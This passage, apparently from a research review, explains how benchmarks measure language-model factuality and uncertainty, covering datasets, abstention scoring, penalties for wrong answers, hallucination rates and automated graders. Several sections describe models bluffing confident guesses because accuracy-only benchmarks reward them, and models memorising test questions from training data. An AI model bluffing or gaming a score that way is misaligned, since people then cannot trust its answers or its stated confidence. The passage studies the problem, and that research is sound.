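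Farquhar and colleagues included SQuAD in their closed-book test of semantic entropy. If a model gives ten different answers to the auto club question, semantic entropy is high and the graded answer is probably wrong, so the question improves the method's AUROC. But the model is uncertain because it was given the question without the paragraph it was written about, so its uncertainty is weak evidence of what it has learned about auto clubs.

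SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added 53,775 questions that crowd workers deliberately wrote to look answerable from a paragraph that doesn't contain the answer. These questions can test whether a model notices that a text lacks the answer. They are unsuitable for testing closed-book whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, because it may well know a fact that the paragraph leaves out.

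CoQA questions depend even more on context. Two crowd workers discussed a passage, one asking questions and the other answering, so later questions refer back to earlier ones. For example, "How old would she be?" follows "Who had a birthday?" and cannot be answered without knowing who "she" is. Kuhn and colleagues therefore supplied the passage when they tested semantic entropy on CoQA. Errors in that setting are usually misreadings of the text, so a high AUROC shows that the method detects misreadings. It may not predict how well the method detects facts that a model never learned.

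Datasets that include passages also allow a test that closed-book questions don't. Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffled some of the words in the passages of CoQA and SQuAD 2.0 and checked whether uncertainty rose with the share of words moved. They didn't need to grade the answers, because they knew how much they had altered each passage.

Researchers often use science datasets alongside the general ones. Tian and colleagues tested stated confidence on SciQ, a set of exam-style questions with four options each and, in most cases, a supporting text. Researchers often remove the options and the text. One question asks what type of organism people commonly use to make cheese and yogurt. The correct option is "mesophilic organisms", and the others are viruses, protozoa and gymnosperms (a group of plants). Without the options, most people would say "bacteria", which is true but doesn't match the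 reference answer.

BioASQ, the life science dataset in the study by Farquhar and colleagues, comes from an annual competition for which experts write both the questions and the answers. This makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but some questions require a list or a summary and so don't suit a short-answer test well. The dataset grows each year, so two papers that report results on BioASQ may have used different questions.

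### Questions generated from a database

Well-known subjects dominate datasets of real queries. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, noticed this in Natural Questions and built PopQA to cover obscure subjects too. They started from Wikidata, which stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. They chose 16 relationships, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, wrote a question template for each, and filled in the subjects. Any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relationship counts as correct. Each question comes with the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article as a measure of popularity.

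Wikipedia traffic is a reasonable proxy for how familiar a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views for a set of names with the probabilities that 22 models gave to those names. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and was positive for every model.

Mallen and colleagues found that models were more accurate on questions about more popular subjects, though the models they tested are now old. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters answered 16% of those 4,000 questions correctly, compared with 15% for a version with 6 billion.

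Popularity affects more recent models in different ways. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of facts Wikidata holds about a subject and scored models on 600 subjects. GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts about the least popular group and 47% about the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures with more popular subjects, and popularity made little difference to Llama 4 Scout's scores.

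Uncertainty researchers use PopQA because it has many questions that models are likely to be unsure about. *MetaFaith* (2025) chose it for that reason and tested mostly small open models on it. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), models answered between about 11% and about 27% of PopQA questions correctly, which gives researchers many errors to study but few correct answers from the least accurate models.

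A method could earn a good AUROC on PopQA just by giving low confidence to unfamiliar names, even if it can't detect whether the model knows the particular fact. Researchers could test for this by using page views to find subjects of similar popularity and comparing confidence with correctness among them. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* left the relation between popularity and confidence to future work.

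The templates also produce some questions that are ambiguous and others that are easy to guess. One question asks for George Rankin's occupation, and the reference answer is "politician". Wikipedia describes one George Rankin as an Australian soldier and politician and another as a British judge, so "soldier" and "judge" are defensible too. Mallen and colleagues found that a model can often infer nationality from a name, and that models asked for a colour tend to give a common one such as red. Accuracy on questions about countries was high even for obscure subjects, which suggests that the models were guessing from clues in the names.

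### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions intended to be hard for models but easy to grade. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

Human trainers wrote the questions. Each question had to be answerable by the end of 2023 and have a single answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so a trainer had to ask which city or which company. The trainer also read four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. This rule selects questions that models sometimes get wrong, which an uncertainty test needs, but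 it also makes the selection depend on the weaknesses of those particular models.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases and the third trainer in 13. The other 28 questions, about 3% of the 1,000, were faulty. Some were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. On others, reputable sources disagreed. Researchers at Google later released a smaller, corrected set called SimpleQA Verified.

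The drawback of this precision is that the questions look little like ordinary ones. About a third of the answers are dates, such as the day, month and year on which a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. A model's uncertainty about such details may not resemble its uncertainty about the things people usually ask.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers professional knowledge instead of trivia, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

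An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed those that were too easy, too similar or ambiguous. For instance, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also rewrote questions that made sense only to someone with the source open, the fault that makes SQuAD unsuitable for closed-book tests. It dropped questions it couldn't fix, such as one about how much copper a mine would produce at a given price. The team made sure the questions were hard enough by testing them on models from many companies. The most accurate models in the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39% correctly.

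An automated process makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions, whereas SimpleQA needed at least two people for every question. It also makes the dataset depend on one model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's style of wording might favour models from the same family. GPT-5 may also fail to detect an ambiguity that a human expert would notice. People reviewed the questions, but a review is a weaker check than having a second person find the answer independently.

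### Why multiple choice is different

Many of the best-known knowledge tests are multiple choice. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects from law to physics, with four options per question. A program can grade the answers exactly by comparing the letter the model chose with the correct letter, without needing a list of alternative names or a judgement about meaning.

Uncertainty is also easier to measure, because researchers can read off the probability the model gives to each letter and calculate the entropy directly. For four options, entropy runs from 0, when one option has all the probability, to $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. Researchers don't need to draw samples or group answers by meaning, so semantic entropy has little to add. This fits the results of Vashurin and colleagues, in which plain sequence probability did better on outputs of one or two characters.

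Multiple-choice options change what the test measures. A model can recognise an answer it could not have produced, as with Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions, or reach it by ruling out the others. High confidence in an option therefore doesn't show that the model would have been confident, or right, without the list.

Lucky guesses are also much more common on multiple-choice tests, and they lower AUROC even when a model's confidence is accurate. A model that knew half the answers on a four-option test, guessed the rest at random and reported its confidence accurately would score about 0.9. The same model would score close to 1 on open questions with answers that are hard to guess. An AUROC of 0.85 is therefore a better result on a multiple-choice test than on a test like SimpleQA, and scores from the two kinds of test shouldn't be compared directly.

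The wrong options can also mislead a model. According to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, models tend to choose the option with the most familiar name, and in several datasets the correct option was often less popular than the wrong ones. A model can then be confidently wrong on a question it would have answered correctly without the options. Multiple choice removes most grading errors, so it is a useful check on results from open questions. It is a poor substitute for them for predicting how a chatbot will behave, since people rarely give a chatbot four answers to pick from.

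### Saturation of the older datasets

*Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019) reports that GPT-2 answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question (who, what, where and so on) would have scored 1%. On TriviaQA, the best system that Joshi and colleagues tested in 2017 scored about 40%, even with documents to read. In 2023 Meta reported 84.5% on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA for a Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters.

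A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, and Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience to overcome the saturation of older tests. Neither source gives current scores on the older datasets to support this. Such scores are hard to find for the newest models because developers now tend to report results on harder tests. The exact number of errors a frontier model would make on TriviaQA today is therefore uncertain, but the trend leaves little doubt that it is small.

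Some of the rise may have come from models seeing the questions in training. Models learn from text on the public web, and TriviaQA's questions were on public websites before anyone made a dataset of them. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) warns that any fixed test set can end up in training data, and cites evidence that MMLU probably has. A model that has memorised a question and its answer will be both confident and right, which improves its results without showing that it can judge its knowledge of anything else. To avoid this, Bang and colleagues generate new questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation, and Jackson and colleagues keep 90% of their questions private.

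Saturation also makes a dataset's faults matter more. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 answers that their best system had apparently got wrong. In three cases the reference answer was incorrect, and in three more the system had given a valid answer missing from the list. The system failed on about 60% of questions, so these six cases correspond to roughly 3.6% of the whole dataset. Such faults hardly matter at that error rate, but if a grader marks only 10% of a stronger model's answers wrong, faults in 3.6% of questions could account for about a third of the apparent errors. On those questions an uncertainty method loses points for giving high confidence to correct answers.

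Papers on uncertainty methods still use the older datasets, mostly with small open models. Kim and colleagues, for instance, used TriviaQA in 2026 with models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. Researchers choose such models partly because many methods need token probabilities or internal states, which companies often withhold for their best models, and partly because drawing ten or more answers to thousands of questions takes far less compute on a small model. The older datasets remain useful because small models still make enough mistakes on them for the scores to be informative, and because results can be compared with those in earlier papers.

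Results from small models may not carry over to the models most people use. The gap between two methods can change even between models from the same company. For example, the gap between stated confidence and semantic entropy changed between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A method that does well with an 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA therefore needs another test on a frontier model, with questions hard enough that the frontier model still gets many of them wrong.

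## Scoring models that may decline to answer

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Replies such as "I don't know" or "I would need to look that up" count as abstention. Researchers can detect abstention from the text of a reply alone, so they can study it in the newest commercial models. But abstention carries less information than a confidence score, because it suggests only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold, which researchers usually don't know.

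AUROC and the Brier score require a correctness label for every answer, and an abstention has none. Researchers therefore count a model's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and combine the counts into a score. The ranking of models can depend heavily on the size of the penalty for wrong answers.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model has the higher accuracy, 64% against 60%, even though it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

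Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. This holds whatever the model believes about the answer, because some answer always has a chance of being right. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns no marks.

They also checked ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune models to do well on such tests, and that this is why models still bluff after training meant to stop it. Their survey shows that the incentive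 exists, but measuring how much bluffing it causes would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy they propose is to deduct points for mistakes and to state the deduction in the question. The instruction would ask the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with confidence $q$ in its answer can then expect to score

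$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The result is positive when $q$ is above $t$ and negative when it is below, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

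The top row is ordinary accuracy, under which every guess has a positive expected score. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that is 80% sure should decline, because the one mistake it expects in five answers costs more than the four correct answers earn. (The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A cost of 2 would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.)

Some exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule in advance, which the researchers consider essential for models too. If a benchmark deducts points without saying so, a model has to guess how cautious to be, because the best level of caution depends on the size of the penalty. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adjust its caution and do well whatever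 the penalty is.

Earlier researchers used penalties for wrong answers, mostly in special tests for hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). Kalai and colleagues want them in the mainstream benchmarks instead, because a developer will not accept lower scores on ten famous tests to gain a higher one on an obscure test. This part of the proposal depends on the people who run those benchmarks agreeing to change them.

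They concede that three outcomes are too few. A model that doesn't know someone's exact birthday might know that it is in the autumn, and saying so would be more useful than refusing to answer or making up a date. A scheme with one threshold also treats every mistake as equally harmful. Even so, it fixes the main fault of plain accuracy, which is the incentive to guess at very low confidence.

### SimpleQA and its F-score

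OpenAI's SimpleQA has a separate grade for declining to answer. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, despite the hedge.

Wei and colleagues calculate two percentages from these verdicts. One is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the other is the share of its attempted answers that were correct. The F-score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect answers and $n$ questions not attempted, it simplifies to

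$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

A wrong answer adds 2 to the F-score's denominator and an abstention adds only 1, so declining is better than being wrong. But the difference is too small to discourage guessing. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with the point, show that a model can expect to gain by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The actual threshold is even lower, at about half the model's current F-score, which follows from comparing the expected F-score with and without one more answer.

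For example, a model with 30 correct answers, 30 incorrect answers and 40 abstentions has an F-score of 37.5%. If it then guesses at the 40 remaining questions and gets 10 right, its F-score rises to 40%. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each mistake lost 1 point, the same guesses would lower its total from 0 to −20.

Wei and colleagues suggest such a penalty as an alternative that avoids the loophole, although someone has to choose its size. The table shows how four of the models they tested in 2024 score with penalties of 1 and 9. Figures are percentages of the questions or points per 100 questions.

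| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 | −171 |

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer reverses their order. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Haiku comes first because it declined three-quarters of the questions, even though it answered only 5% correctly. These penalties were applied after the models had answered, and a model told about a penalty of 9 might have declined far more often. The changes in ranking illustrate why Kalai and colleagues think no model can be best in general when the penalty is unstated.

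Some large differences in behaviour also barely affect the F-score. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini had nearly the same accuracy, 8.6% and 8.1%, but GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of the questions wrongly and o1-mini 63.4%. Their F-scores were 8.6% and 9.4%. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, may use that reasoning to recognise when they don't know something.

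### SimpleQA's two calibration tests

Counts of refusals don't show how confident a model was in the answers it gave, so Wei and colleagues ran two further tests. One compared each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with confidence, but for all four of the OpenAI models they discuss, stated confidence was higher than accuracy justified. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not overconfident.

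In the other test, the researchers asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, took the most common answer, and compared its frequency with its accuracy. A calibrated model would be right on 70% of the questions where its most common answer came up 70 times. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

OpenAI's best model of the time therefore overstated its confidence when asked for a number, but the consistency of its answers was a fairly accurate guide to whether they were correct. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by their text instead of their meaning, which makes a model look less consistent than it is. This may have hidden some overconfidence, though probably not much for names and dates.

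### AA-Omniscience's three measures

AA-Omniscience, the test of professional knowledge from 2025, uses a penalty of 1. Its grader has a fourth verdict, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

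$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c + p + i + a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score, called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, not by the total number of answers it gave.

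At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above 0: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues concluded that all the others were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The share of wrong answers and the approximate net scores in the table below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
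|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 declined fewer of the rest, so it gave more wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but still scored below 0 because it answered so few questions correctly.

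Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, or about 53%. These figures imply that about 40% of its answers were wrong and its hallucination rate was around 85%. Reading 85% as the share of all answers that were wrong would overstate its errors by a factor of two.

Scores then rose quickly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 points in standings from Artificial Analysis, the model-testing company where Jackson and colleagues work. In October the company moved to version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are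 not comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the standings at the start of November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

The missing figures follow from the formulas. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. It declined or partially answered the other 10%, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Per 100 questions, it gave about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but about 17 fewer wrong ones.

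Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would leave the two models almost level, with about 57 points for Fable 5.1 and 56 for Carbon. With a penalty of 3 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, Fable 5.1 would drop to about 2 and Carbon to about 45. Someone who can check every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the better choice for anyone who will act on the answers without checking them.

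### What the hallucination rate measures

The hallucination rate does not measure how well a model knows its own limits. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 60% sure of every answer on a 100-question test, and 1 point is deducted for each wrong answer. Each answer has an expected score of +0.2, so the model should attempt every question. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of +20, but its hallucination rate is 40/40, or 100%, the worst possible value. If it declined every question, its hallucination rate would be 0%, and its net score would also fall to 0.

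The hallucination rate can even go from 0% to 100% when a model becomes more willing to guess, with no change in its knowledge or its awareness of that knowledge. The model described earlier knows 50 of 100 answers and has narrowed each of the others to two possibilities. If it declines the uncertain questions, it gets 50 right, for a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 0%. If it guesses, it gets 75 right and 25 wrong, for the same net score but a hallucination rate of 100%.

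The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers when it would be wrong. It depends on both how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how much confidence the model requires before it answers. The rate alone doesn't separate these two factors, so it should not be called a calibration score, but it is still useful to someone who wants to know how often a model will answer questions it can't get right.

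The hallucination rate can also rise when a model replaces refusals with correct answers, because its denominator excludes correct answers. If Fable 5.1 replaced one refusal in every 100 questions with a correct answer, its rate would go up from 22/32 to 22/31. Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, an average of nine benchmarks in which accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would add 0.10 points through accuracy and remove 0.11 through the hallucination rate, so the model's index score would fall by about 0.01 points. The net score doesn't have this problem.

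The measures can give conflicting comparisons of successive models. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Their net scores were level because the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The hallucination rate alone suggests a marked decline in reliability, which overstates the change.

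GPT-6 Astra is a clearer improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. It gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it would score higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. If OpenAI had only made the model more reluctant to answer, it would probably have given fewer right answers too. The model must therefore have learned more, become better at recognising what it doesn't know, or both.

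### Models that decline everything, and the wording of the prompt

A model that declines every question is useless but makes no mistakes. Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score of 0 would have ranked fourth out of 36 at the launch. They note that no model came close to declining everything. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

A later model, MiniCPM5-1B, came closer. This very small model had the lowest hallucination rate in the September 2026 standings, at 1%. A model of that size is unlikely to know much about law or medicine, so it must have declined nearly every question. Even if it knew nothing, its net score would have been about −1, better than GPT-5's at the launch. A low hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of questions that the model attempted. The leading models now have net scores above 40, so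 a score of 0 no longer looks impressive, but a ranking by hallucination rate alone still puts a model that declines nearly every question in first place.

How often a model declines also depends on the prompt's instructions. The AA-Omniscience prompt asks models to be clear when they don't know, and adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A mistake costs 1 point, so the best policy is to answer whenever confidence is above 50%, but the prompt doesn't mention the penalty or give a threshold. A model that followed the instruction strictly and declined 100 questions on which it was 70% sure would score 0 on them, whereas answering them all would give an expected score of 40.

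Such instructions can change behaviour a great deal, as Kim and colleagues found by inviting models to say "I don't know", but they can also fail. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that rarely abstains may therefore be badly calibrated, interpret the instruction loosely, or ignore it.

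Stating the threshold would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the same questions with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and see whether the model changes which questions it answers. Kalai and colleagues call the ideal result behavioural calibration, meaning that the model answers exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. The model that is 60% sure of everything would answer every question at 0.5 and none at 0.75.

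To check this, researchers would need to look at the declined questions as well as the answers. A model that answers only when it is certain will exceed 90% accuracy at every threshold, but it will decline many questions that it should attempt when the threshold is 0.5. Researchers could ask the model for its best guess on the declined questions, with no penalty for wrong answers, to find out how many it could have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass this test.

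## Deciding whether an answer is correct

All the scores described so far, from AUROC to the Omniscience Index, depend on labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect. People could assign these labels fairly reliably, but reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers usually use a program instead. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on uncertainty in generated text. To grade answers, 26 of them used language models, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or approximate string matching, and 11 used similarity of meaning. (Some used more than one method.) Of the 61 papers with an automated grader, only 14 checked it against human judgments.

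### How each grader works

Exact match is the strictest rule. It accepts an answer only if the answer is identical to one of the reference answers after a program converts both to lower case and removes punctuation and articles such as "the". A looser version accepts any answer that contains a reference answer.

One SimpleQA question asks who was governor of Assam, in India, from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The reference answer is "Sri Prakasa". The reply "It was Sri Prakasa" is right, but it fails exact match because of the two extra words.

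Token F1 gives partial credit. It ignores word order and compares the words in the answer with the words in the reference. Precision, $P$, is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "Sri Prakasa", the reply "It was Sri Prakasa" has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. A correct twelve-word reply that includes the name has a precision of 2/12 and an F1 of 0.29. To compute AUROC, researchers must mark each answer correct or incorrect, so they choose an F1 threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.3, the four-word reply is marked correct and the twelve-word reply incorrect.

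If an answer of $n$ words contains all of an $r$-word reference, its F1 score simplifies to $2r/(n+r)$. With a two-word reference, a correct answer fails a threshold of 0.5 once it reaches 7 words, a threshold of 0.3 at 12 words, and a threshold of 0.1 at 39 words.

ROUGE-L takes word order into account. The program finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side, and computes precision and recall from its length. Most researchers use the F1 of the two. Some use recall alone, which doesn't fall when the answer gets longer.

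| Reply | Right or wrong | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Prakasa | right | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| It was Sri Prakasa | right | fail | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Sri Prakasa was governor of Assam between February and May in 1949 | right | fail | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Prakasa, Sri | right | fail | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It was not Sri Prakasa | wrong | fail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
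| Sri Krishna | wrong | fail | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No F1 threshold separates the right replies from the wrong ones, because the wrong answer "Sri Krishna" shares a word with the reference and scores higher than the correct twelve-word reply. Requiring a recall of 1 accepts the twelve-word reply but also accepts the denial. Santilli and colleagues point out that a model can also reach full recall by listing several guesses along with the right answer.

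Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them. SentenceBERT makes one vector for each text. BERTScore makes one for each token, matches every token with the most similar token in the other text, and combines the results into a precision, a recall and an F1. These methods can recognise synonyms, but a wrong answer on the right topic may also be close to the reference. They also need a threshold above which an answer counts as correct, and researchers have used values from 0.4 to 0.9.

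A language model used as a judge receives the question, the reference answer, the reply and instructions for deciding whether the reply is correct. It can recognise a paraphrase, a negation or a date in another format, and usually needs no threshold. Some judges are smaller models trained to compare texts, such as AlignScore, which scores how well one text agrees with another. A judge takes more computation than a string rule, and its verdict can depend on the wording of the instructions. A large model may also rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer.

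### Early evidence against string rules

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how often exact match rejects good answers. They collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, the closed-book version of Natural Questions. Two of the researchers used a search engine to judge each answer, without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer. A third settled their 202 disagreements.

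InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement when it received only the question. With 64 worked examples in its prompt, which showed it the short style of the reference answers, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgement. Human judges rated it the most accurate of the 12 systems, although ten scored higher by exact match. Much of the apparent gap between systems was therefore due to the style of their answers.

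Exact match rejected 493 answers that the human judges accepted. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as a reference answer, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6% answered questions that call for a list or have many valid answers, and 15.0% gave a different level of detail, such as a year instead of a full date. About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

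Language-model judges corrected most of these mistakes but made others. InstructGPT still wrongly rejected 149 of the 493 answers, and GPT-4 rejected 137. When InstructGPT answered questions without examples in its prompt, its replies were often long, and 47 of its 86 wrong answers contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30 of those 47, while GPT-4 accepted 9. This difference suggested that better models would make fewer of these mistakes, but Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that there was no substitute for human evaluation at the time.

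Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, ran a larger comparison with a dataset called EVOUNA. They judged five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. The table shows how often each grader agreed with their verdicts on Natural Questions. Under the string rule, an answer from the retrieval system, which gives short answers, had to match a reference answer exactly. Answers from the other systems only had to contain one.

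| System that answered | String rule | BERTScore | GPT-3.5 as judge | A second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system (DPR and FiD) | 89.7% | 75.1% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 69.5% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 82.5% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 96.6% |
| Bing Chat | 82.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 95.5% |

No automated grader's agreement came close to the second person's on the chatbots' answers. The string rule seldom accepted a wrong answer but often rejected a right one, such as "September 8, 2010" when the reference was "8 September 2010". GPT-3.5 was the best automated grader for short answers, but its agreement fell to 69.5% on Bing Chat's replies, which had extra information and unusual formatting. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 80.4%, but lowered its agreement on the retrieval system's short answers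 from 93.6% to 90.2%.

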